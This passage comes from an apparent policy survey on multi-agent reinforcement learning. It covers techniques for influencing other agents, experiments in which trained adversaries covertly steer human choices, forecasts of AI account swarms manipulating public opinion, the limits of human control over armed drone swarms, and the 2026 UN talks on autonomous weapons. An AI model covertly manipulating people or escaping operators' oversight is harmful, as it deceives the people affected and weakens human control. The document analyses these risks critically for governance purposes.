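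Suppose drone A goes north or south with equal probability, and drone B sees this and picks the other zone 90% of the time. If A has gone north, B goes south with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average. The influence reward is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If B ignored A, the reward would be 0. But the reward is the same whether B turns south because A has the north covered or because A is flying straight at B. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also points out that the reward ignores whether influence benefits anyone.

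Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two simulated games in which agents gather apples, and each agent can gain in the short run by behaving selfishly. Groups with the reward collected more apples in total than groups without it. In one of the games, an influencer learned to move only when going after an apple. The other agents couldn't always see the apples, but they could see the influencer, so its movement signaled to them that apples were present.

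Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might also gain influence in uncooperative ways, such as by getting in each other's way. They argue that a message channel avoids this because the listener can ignore messages that don't help it. That holds if the listener learns from its own reward and has enough time to discover which messages are worthless. A simulated agent has millions of steps to do this, but a person may have only one evening before an election. A speaker can also be helpful for months and then mislead once.

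The influence reward acts on other agents, while *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* rewards a team for its joint effect on the environment. In its main example, two agents must push the same box to a wall. Neither can move a box much alone, and they get no reward until it reaches the wall, so most teams never discover what to do. The method estimates how much more each feature of the environment changes under the agents' chosen actions than if one of them acted at random. It gives extra weight to features that rarely change, such as the boxes' positions, and to those the team has already been working on. It solved the task, but QMIX and three methods designed to improve exploration did not.

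The formula in that experiment works on any list of features the designer supplies. The experiment did not involve influence over people, but if the list included the position of a crowd standing still, the agents could earn a reward for making it move. A reviewer would have to look at the list of features as well as the method.

### Moving a group through one member

Guiding every agent in a large team takes a lot of communication. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether guiding one agent could be enough. It can be, because many tasks have several equally good solutions, and guiding one agent can determine which of them the team adopts. The two search drones, for example, earn 10 with either convention. If an operator wants A in the north, fixing A's policy there is enough, because B then earns more by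 going south and learns to do so.

The method adds a small network to one chosen agent. This network takes in the agent's observations and a measure of the extra outcome the operator wants, and its output feeds into the agent's decision network. The chosen agent's reward is the team's reward plus a bonus for that outcome. The other agents receive only the team's reward.

One of the tests was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave one agent a bonus for following "5 Save", a convention human players use to interpret hints. The agent learned to follow it reliably while still pursuing the main task. When they applied the same network to every agent, the team played about as well but often failed to settle on the convention. These results are averages over five training runs.

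The method works only under strict conditions. The operator has to know in advance how the agents' decisions affect each other, which is hard to establish outside a simulation, and the extra goal must not conflict with the team's task. The researchers also picked the agent themselves and left how to choose the best one for future work. The results therefore support the claim that one agent can decide which of several acceptable outcomes a group reaches, but they don't show that a planted agent can turn a group against its own interests. Even this limited influence could matter a good deal to anyone who prefers a different outcome.

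| Technique | What it acts on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent shaping** | How another agent learns | Mostly two-player games between programs |
| **Social influence reward** | What other agents do next | Simulated agents gathering apples |
| **Focusing influence** | The environment | Simulated boxes, StarCraft battles and football |
| **Targeted intervention** | Other learners, through one agent | Simulated navigation and Hanabi |

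### Experiments on people

None of the studies above tested any of these four techniques on people. Psychologists and computer scientists have, however, asked how far a program can steer a person who is learning by trial and error.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* describes a competition to influence people's choices. A participant chooses between two options 100 times, and each choice may bring a reward. The competitors decide which trials carry a reward for each option, and try to get people to prefer one of the two. They must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither is better overall.

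In the 2020 paper *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Amir Dezfouli and Richard Nock of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics trained adversaries to solve such problems. They fitted a neural network to records of how people had played, so that it imitated human choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, and tested the adversary on real people.

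In the task with two options, people picked the one the adversary favoured about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. In a second task, which tested self-control, participants had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. They made almost a quarter more mistakes when the adversary chose the order of the symbols than when the order was random. The third task was an investment game in which people entrusted money to the adversary, which decided how much to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible for itself and another to even out the earnings, and both succeeded.

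This is the best evidence that the basic method also works on people, and it looks a lot like opponent shaping with a human in place of the naive learner. The steering was also covert. But the sessions were short, the stakes were low, and each person faced a single adversary without friends or news sources to consult. We can't infer from a 70% share of clicks on a coloured box how easily a program could change someone's vote.

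The explanations that accompany AI advice also influence people's decisions. In later experiments, researchers modelled how people combine the advice with the explanation, then altered the explanations to steer decisions in a chosen direction. The method worked for both harmful and harmless aims, and participants often did not notice anything unusual.

The same approach can also benefit the people it models. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used an online investment game in which players decided how much of their money to share, and a rule determined how the proceeds were divided. The researchers trained a policy to find a rule that players would vote for. A majority of real players voted for the learned rule over rules that humans had designed. The learned rule compensated players who had started with less and penalised those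 who contributed little.

Both projects modelled people and optimised against the model. They differ mainly in the reward and in whether the people affected had a say. The Democratic AI players experienced both rules and could reject the learned one, although a majority vote still leaves a minority with a rule it didn't want. *Deep mechanism design* adds that such rules may fail when people try to game them. Participants who know that their behaviour will train the system might even act differently to shift the final rule in their favour.

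### Persuasion by coordinated accounts

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues (2025) expect operators to run large numbers of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and work towards a common goal. Each account would write in its own style and adjust to how people respond. Together, the accounts could make a fringe opinion seem widely held.

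The article is a forecast, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Carroll and colleagues cite a study from 2023 or earlier in which political messages written by language models were as persuasive as ones written by people. Models have become far more capable since then. Software can also clearly run many accounts at once. The evidence is weakest for the combined effect. A reader who sees 50 apparently independent people agree may be more convinced than one who reads a single good argument, but a convincing test would have to measure this in a real community, where people also hear from family, colleagues and the other side.

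Language-model agents are the main concern here, and MARL adds little that an operator would need. To coordinate the accounts against the bridge, the operator could give every agent the same written brief and a shared list of the posts that got the most replies. The agents would then be a swarm in the broad sense, but they would not have been trained together. To use MARL, the operator would have to choose a reward, such as the number of residents who sign a petition, and run enough campaigns to learn from it. Signatures come in slowly and for many reasons, so it would be very hard to tell which of 300 accounts had prompted them.

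That could change if operators had good simulations of the public to train on. The shaping experiments with language models also suggest this, since they show that one model can learn to steer another. Garcia Segura and colleagues don't know whether free conversation would make steering easier or harder. Conversation would give an agent more ways to influence its opponent, but it would also give the opponent more ways to notice.

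### From two players to a population

Recommender systems, which decide what people see on social media, are probably the closest thing to learned influence on a whole population. Changes to these systems can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, according to research reviewed by Carroll and colleagues. Platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts by hand, which suggests that the software had learned to exploit both, although the way posts spread between users could also explain part of the pattern. Several platforms were considering reinforcement learning aimed at long-term results, in part to reduce clickbait. A system that plans over months would also have time to change its users slowly, which would be harder to detect.

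Outsiders can rarely check how the system has changed its users, because the companies control the models and the data. Even with full access, someone would have to choose whether to compare the system's effects with those of random posts, a competitor's app or no social media at all. Each comparison gives a different answer to how much the system changed people and whether the change was bad.

Training is another obstacle. By Lee, Wang and colleagues' count, M-FOS went through about 2.8 million simulated lifetimes, each a full series of matches from a fresh start, to learn to cooperate with itself in the prisoner's dilemma. An operator can't restart a real town that many times, so it would have to train on simulated people and hope that real ones react the same way. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed that this can work for one person making simple choices. But people in a town also persuade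 each other, so an error in the simulation of one resident would spread to everyone that resident talks to.

Researchers could test part of this step without running a covert campaign by recruiting groups of volunteers who agree in advance to possible deception and having them discuss a made-up local issue for several weeks. Some groups would include agents trained together on a shared reward, others would include the same number of agents following a written plan, and the rest would have no agents. Comparing the first two conditions would show what MARL adds, and a survey a month later would show whether any influence lasted.

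## Human control over many weapons acting together

A commander who sends out a swarm of armed drones also has to steer a group from outside, and do so lawfully. Official texts use different terms for the human role, including "human-machine interaction" and human oversight, as Bode notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) uses "human control" broadly, to mean people's influence on a mission's outcome.

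People want human control over weapons so that someone can judge whether an attack is lawful, stop it if the situation changes, and answer for the result. Judging lawfulness includes checking that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. One officer can often do all of this for a single guided missile, but every part is harder with a group of learned agents.

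Most of the engineering research that Verbruggen reviews concerns swarms in general, not swarms with learned behavior. In 2019, Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be decades away. That forecast now looks too slow, because several uncrewed US combat jets have flown in formation. The control problems still apply, and learned policies add another because engineers can't read the rules those policies follow.

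### Where the group's decision lies

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, conclude that direct control of each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. If twenty drones each choose between five actions, the group has

$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

possible joint actions at every step, or about 95 trillion. A person who could check a billion of them per second would need more than 26 hours for a single step. The count exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because most of these combinations differ in ways nobody cares about. The operator mainly needs to know where the drones are going and whether they are about to fire. But somebody has to choose in advance what the operator's screen will leave out.

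No single drone decides for the group, since each one chooses only its own actions. An investigator could recover a drone's full record of what it observed and did without finding a plan for the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that this fits badly with international humanitarian law, which treats each attack as the product of one discrete decision. The argument has some force, but a commander still makes one such decision by launching the swarm. The important question is then whether the commander knows enough at launch to judge what will follow.

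How widely the decision is spread depends partly on the system's design. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare four arrangements. Under centralised control, one robot receives the orders and gives every other robot its task. Hierarchical control adds squad leaders. Under ensemble-level control, the whole group receives a general command and the robots work out among themselves how to carry it out. Under behavioural control, each robot stores a library of programmed behaviours and the operator picks one.

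Centralised control is more predictable than ensemble-level control, but an enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying the central robot, unless another can take over. Ensemble-level control has no such weak point and needs little communication, which suits a battlefield with jamming, but the swarm's specific actions are hard to foresee. Behavioural control is fairly predictable until something happens that nobody programmed for. MARL teams that act on their own observations most resemble ensemble-level control, so militaries that use them give up some predictability for the resilience that makes such teams attractive.

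Operators steer swarms mostly by indirect means. Verbruggen describes four, drawing on the survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* by Kolling, Walker and colleagues. An operator can switch to another set of programmed tactics, change a setting such as the distance between machines, take over one machine that the others respond to, or place virtual signals in the environment that attract or repel the machines. Each method changes what individual machines do, and the operator has to predict how the group will behave as a result. If the machines follow a learned policy, even a small change in spacing may put them in situations that never came up in training.

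The timing of orders also matters. If a swarm has half scattered, repeated orders to regroup can scatter it further, so an operator sometimes does better to wait. Waiting is a problem for anyone who needs to stop an attack. Verbruggen cites researchers who think aborting a mission might be difficult once a swarm behaves dangerously.

### Six seconds per drone

In a second example, also with invented numbers, one person supervises twenty drones, and each drone needs a decision every two minutes. The operator then has six seconds per decision, without a break. If a proper check takes a minute, one operator can supervise only two drones, and the swarm needs ten operators.

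Even a very fast operator falls behind, because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose each check takes $s = 5$ seconds, so that the operator is busy for a share $\rho = 5/6$ of the time. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait before the operator even looks at one:

$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)} = 12.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 12 seconds. If each check took six seconds, the queue would keep growing.

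Operators who can't keep up may start approving requests without examining them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, raised this problem at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing on *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* in Washington on 16 September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told members of Congress, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The person who makes the final decision may also lack the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation.

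The hearing dealt largely with software that recommends targets, and the testimony is expert opinion rather than a measurement of how many drones one person can handle. But the testimony fits research cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which shows that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene.

Operators who only watch a system tire less but get bored, and if an emergency forces them to take over, they need time to understand what has happened. Verbruggen reports that operators also struggle to tell what state a swarm is in, since its appearance doesn't always show how well it is performing. Software built for the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which is meant to direct a mixed fleet, will have to solve both problems to give one person real control.

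### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person can approve each strike, supervise the weapons with the power to veto a strike, or set limits on area, time and target type before launch. These forms of control fail in different ways.

| | Approving each strike | Supervising with a veto | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person decides** | Whether each strike goes ahead | Which strikes to stop | Where, when and against what the group may act |
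| **If the person is overloaded** | Strikes wait, or approval becomes a reflex | Unchecked strikes go ahead | No direct effect after launch |
| **If the link fails** | No new strikes | Strikes go ahead, unless the drones have orders to halt | Strikes continue within the limits |
| **Main weakness** | Too little time for each decision | Errors that nobody notices | Changes after launch |

If an operator doesn't respond, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead with the strike. Suppose three drones under a veto system each give ten seconds' notice at the same moment, and checking a target takes five seconds. The operator can check two, and the third drone fires unless the operator stops all of them. When operators are overloaded or communications are jammed, a veto therefore protects civilians much less than an approval requirement, provided that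 operators don't approve strikes by reflex.

In CODE, a DARPA research programme, drones recommended actions, and a supervisor could accept them, reject them or ask for more data. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the group to a pack of wolves, with a few sophisticated members and a shared plan, and CODE's manager didn't consider it a swarm. A person can also give approval at a higher level, by choosing a target and authorising the swarm as a whole to attack it. The drones then settle which of them carries out the attack. If twenty drones face four targets, the operator makes four decisions instead of twenty. The operator still chooses the targets, but the drones' policy largely determines the timing and manner of the attack.

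Limits set before a mission require no work from the operator during it. When the US Air Force started testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their paths as they flew, so the planners had to think in terms of a "box" of airspace instead. Military planners were already used to such boxes, since crewed aircraft also search for targets within assigned areas.

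Either the commander or someone else may set the limits. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. For the ship-based Aegis, commanders write rules for each new mission, and a person has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from modes that its designers programmed. Patriot therefore relies more on judgements its designers made before the battle. The same is true of a swarm with a fixed set of tactics, and of a learned policy whose developers chose the reward months earlier.

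Limiting an attack to a chosen area protects civilians only if there are none in that area. In a test near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago, ten drones attacked without human intervention, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died. According to the manufacturer, AI identified the targets and the operators expected everything in the chosen area to die. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

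In July 2026, a Russian drone flying without a link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had set it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The limit on target type did not protect people close to the flight path. This case involved a single drone, and the accounts of the Bakhmut test don't establish that the ten drones used there had learned to coordinate.

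A group of weapons also needs limits on what it does in total, because a commander who has approved the risk of one drone has not yet judged the risk of the whole group. Suppose each of twenty drones has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian during a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone does so is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Drones that share one policy are likely to make the same errors under the same conditions, so the chance of any harm may be nearer 2%, but all twenty drones could then cause harm at once.

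Policy debates mostly contrast two principles. Humanitarian groups want "meaningful human control", often with a person approving the use of force. US doctrine has relied on "appropriate human judgment", which puts more weight on testing, training and sound design, and so can accommodate swarms that act faster than people can follow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that neither principle includes a way to measure whether a system meets it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo from January 2026 apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

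A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal use of such weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", oversight alone would satisfy this requirement, and watching twenty drones is much weaker control than approving each strike. The bill would also have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would help keep them from deferring to the software, but nobody could do it in six seconds.

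### Testing a group that keeps changing

A developer can test every drone in a swarm individually and still not know how the swarm will behave. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out group behaviour from the rules of its members. Verbruggen attributes the difficulty to messages arriving out of sync, to no machine having complete information, and to the randomness engineers often add so that the machines don't all do the same thing at once. Errors are also hard to reproduce, because they may depend on a rare combination of positions and messages. Verbruggen doesn't consider the problem insoluble, and researchers are working on it, but for now developers have to test whole groups.

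Such testing takes many runs. If a swarm fails with probability $p$ per mission, the chance that it completes $n$ independent test missions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a thousand, testers need 2,995 missions without a failure, because that is when this chance falls to 5% at $p = 0.001$. The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning at one test site can fit a system too closely to that site. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might then fail in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical terrain.

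Retraining can invalidate earlier test results, even when the new version is as good as the old one. For example, the two search drones might learn the convention "A north, B south" and pass every test with the full reward of 10. After retraining, they use "A south, B north" and pass again. If a crew updates drone B but not drone A, both drones go north and the team earns 0. Testing each version separately would not have revealed this failure. In a swarm of twenty interchangeable drones, two software versions can appear in 19 mixtures, so testers would have to check each one or ensure that no mixed group ever flies.

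The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define which updates are substantial enough to need one, or how often testers should re-examine a model that keeps learning. One criterion is whether the group behaves differently in a fixed set of test missions, though this misses changes that appear only in other situations. Counting changed parameters would be a worse criterion, because a small change early in training can leave the two drones with completely different conventions.

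### Who answers for a group's action

Suppose a drone flies low over a road and a frightened civilian driver swerves. A second drone, trained on battles in which enemy vehicles often swerved, attacks the car. It would not have attacked if the first drone had not frightened the driver. The developers chose the training battles, a test team accepted the results, and a commander launched both drones. All of them contributed to the attack, though perhaps nobody intended to harm a civilian.

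Assigning blame for an accident resembles dividing a shared reward. Methods such as the Shapley value, which set the tracking cameras' rewards, can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't determine who is to blame. For example, the drone that contributed most to an accident might only have filmed the road, and its operator might have done nothing wrong.

Some lawyers argue that existing law is enough, because commanders remain responsible for the weapons they launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz answers that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors would probably not charge a commander whose system killed someone unforeseeably and out of sight. Companies may also escape responsibility. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* previews testimony by Bonnie Docherty, a law lecturer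 at Harvard, on how hard it is to hold operators or companies accountable for unpredictable machines they can't understand.

Responsibility can also have a basis other than criminal intent. A military could discipline an officer for launching a swarm outside the conditions in which it had passed its tests, without showing that the officer meant to kill anyone in particular. This would be fair only if the officer had received the test results and had the power to refuse the mission. Otherwise the officer would take the blame for other people's decisions, a problem Verbruggen also warns about. Verbruggen adds that people may feel less responsible when they act through many connected machines.

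Good records would help with both problems. Developers could log each version of the policy, and commanders could log the limits they set. The drones' own logs are less certain to be available, because a drone that explodes on its target may destroy its log, and jamming can prevent it from sending one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in such cases nobody can verify what the drones detected, even after the strike.

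### When two swarms meet

Testing becomes harder still if the other side also uses a learned system. In a simple model, a border-defence system sends up 1.5 drones for every drone it detects. Its developers test it against a cautious opponent that sends up half as many drones as it detects. The opponent starts with 16 drones, the system sends 24, the opponent answers with 12, the system with 18 and the opponent with 9. Each side sends fewer drones each time, so the system passes the test.

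The country across the border has built and tested a system in the same way. When the two systems meet, the same 16 drones lead to 24, then 36, 54 and 81. If one side responds with $a$ times as many drones as it sees and the other with $b$ times as many, a confrontation grows whenever $ab > 1$. The product was 0.75 in testing but is 2.25 in the real encounter. Each developer could have found the problem only by testing against something like the other's system, which each country would keep secret.

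Real systems would have more options than launching drones, and people could intervene between rounds if the exchanges were slow enough. But learned agents do sometimes behave this way. The two LOLA agents did so in the game of Chicken, although a toy game is weak evidence of what would happen at a real border.

Misunderstanding could start a confrontation even if neither system overreacts. Verbruggen argues that if a swarm's own operators struggle to tell what it is doing, an adversary will find it even harder. Outsiders may not be able to tell an armed swarm from one that only carries cameras, and an unarmed swarm that strays into foreign airspace could look like an attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a border system that misclassifies warning shots as hostile fire and fires back, or recommends that soldiers do.

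### Whether firm limits can beat a tired operator

Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people are not very predictable either. Operators get tired, bored and frightened, and Verbruggen acknowledges that each impairs their performance. A policy running on the same hardware doesn't tire during a long shift. If a commander confines it to a small area of open sea for ten minutes, with no civilian ships nearby, its behaviour may be easier to predict than that of an exhausted person deciding every six seconds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also reject the idea that coordination between machines always means a loss of human control.

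The reply is strongest for narrow tasks such as defending a ship against missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) grants that the case for military autonomy is serious, but stresses that trained systems don't behave reliably outside their training conditions. Proposals now extend autonomous targeting to cities and ground combat, where those conditions are much harder to guarantee. Predictability isn't enough either, because a policy could predictably mistake ambulances for troop carriers. The comparison with a tired operator also assumes that the military has no alternative, when it could assign more operators, shorten their shifts or fly fewer drones.

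Simmons-Edler and colleagues want performance benchmarks for specific tasks, audits of failures, tests in unfamiliar conditions and monitoring after deployment. To support the claim about tired operators, the tests would also have to make the comparison directly:

- The same missions should go to the bounded swarm, to rested operators and to operators at the end of a long shift. They should include civilians, surrendering soldiers and targets that turn out to be something else.
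- Testers should count wrongful strikes and failures to stop separately from military success, since a good average score could hide both.
- The whole group should fly with jammed links, missing drones and faulty sensors, and testers should record how often any drone leaves its limits and how long a stop order takes to reach all of them.
- An independent team should train new opponents against the finished policy, as Littman did in the soccer game.
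- After each update, the developer should repeat the tests, and the commander who sets the limits should receive the results.

Networked weapons need testing even when they only choose from preset tactics. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes a US trial in December 2020 in which just two networked weapons chose their behaviour from a programmed set of tactics and bombed the wrong target.

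## Laws and policies on military use and surveillance

The main rules on military AI and surveillance apply to weapons and uses of AI, regardless of the learning method. Most take effect only once someone builds a weapon or sells a product, so almost none apply to a university group that publishes a coordination algorithm.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Stages it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
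| **UN experts' text on autonomous weapons** | Nobody so far | Human judgement and control over weapons that select targets | Integration, deployment, individual use |
| **Article 36 of Additional Protocol I** | States that joined the protocol | A legal review of every new weapon | A state's own weapons research, integration, deployment |
| **US Directive 3000.09** | The US military | Testing, senior approval and human judgment | Integration, deployment, individual use |
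| **Political Declaration and REAIM texts** | Nobody, though states can endorse them | Responsible design, testing and use of military AI | Integration, deployment, individual use |
| **EU AI Act** | Companies and public bodies, but not for military or national-security uses | Limits on biometric identification, duties for high-risk systems | Integration, deployment, individual use |
| **Suppliers' usage limits** | Customers who accept them | Whatever the contract specifies | Deployment, individual use |

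### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings writing "elements of an instrument", which could become a treaty, guidelines or something in between.

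The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as "one or more weapons" integrated with other technology so that, together, they can identify, choose and attack a target with no operator stepping in. A system still counts if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects.

According to a United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained on the last day that the final definition depends on what a system can do. He said the group had not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore meets the definition even if its maker expected an operator to choose them.

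The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". If soldiers order drones to attack any tank in a valley, the drones decide which objects to attack and so meet the definition. If the soldiers have identified a particular formation themselves, the chair's explanation implies that a system sent against it does not. The ten drones near Bakhmut would count because their operators chose only an area. Twenty drones sent against six tanks that an officer had identified might not count, even though their coordination would be entirely learned, with the policy deciding which drone attacks which tank, when and from where.

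The December draft does not mention swarms. The phrase "one or more weapons" is broad enough to treat a whole swarm as one system, and a later version, which Israel discussed in another United Nations transcript, refers to components that "operate together". But the draft does not specify whether twenty cooperating drones are one system or twenty, which affects how its recommended limit on the number of autonomous engagements per system would apply. If the limit were one, the swarm could attack once if it counted as a single system and twenty times if each drone counted separately.

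### How the text describes human control

Under the December draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through several measures:

- Commanders operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
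- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these are limits that a commander sets before launch, and none requires a person to approve each strike. The measure on real-time learning would also have little effect on MARL as researchers now use it, because the air-combat policies train in simulation and then stay fixed. Nor would it stop a crew from retraining its drones overnight and loading the new policy in the morning, since the crew has intervened. A separate provision calls for a new review after any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft does not define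 "significant", an omission that Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found in the Pentagon's directive.

The draft also prohibits the use of these weapons if commanders cannot anticipate and limit their effects as required by international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). For a swarm, this could be the most demanding rule in the text, because group behaviour is hard to predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the prohibition together with a requirement in the July 2026 draft that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both.

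The experts kept only part of this. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair stopped the clock. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on that last day revising the text behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further losses.

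| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| **Applicable law** | International law in general | The law of armed conflict only |
| **Ethics** | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| **Design and development** | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| **Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability** | Required | Removed |
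| **Human review of targets that AI has identified** | Required before an attack | Removed |

The new word order in the first row matters because in "control and human judgment" the word "human" no longer clearly applies to control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate said that Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the words should not be read as requiring constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

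The loss of the predictability requirement matters more for learned swarms. A state can still declare that it anticipates what its swarm will do, but other states now have less basis in the text for asking how it knows. Human Rights Watch still considers the report sufficient for starting treaty negotiations because it contains a definition, affirms the need for human control and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

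The ICRC wanted two further rules that the final drafts left out. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning can return to ordinary use by the afternoon, and a weapon programmed to recognise the bus would not detect the change.

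The text barely covers research. The December draft applied the prohibitions to "design, development, and use" and recommended legal reviews of weapons from the study stage onwards. The references to design and development have since been removed, so the reviews are now the main link to the stages before use. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data. That is one state's reading, but it shows how hard it would be to use the report against a published algorithm.

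### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the CCW's members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher number halfway through the conference, though JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

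Russia and the United States opposed a negotiating mandate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, though unusually detailed. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

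On 21 November the states agreed that the expert group would draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and also a glass half full or half empty.

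States that want a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that national interpretations are diverging. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate for discussion alone would resolve nothing. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia replied that existing humanitarian law already applies in full. It saw no convincing case for more prohibitions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. China and Britain wanted a further mandate that everyone could accept.

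Russia is right that existing law already covers these weapons, as the experts' text affirms. But that law mainly requires results, such as sparing civilians and keeping harm proportionate. It doesn't set how many drones one person may supervise or how many test missions a swarm must pass. If states leave those questions to each military, the answers will probably differ widely.

Creutz (2026) observes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that a single great power can block a decision under consensus. The new mandate could therefore end in 2028 with nothing binding. Løvold concludes that states should pursue a treaty elsewhere. They could do so at the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. However, a vote for more discussion doesn't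 commit a state to accepting limits on its own weapons.

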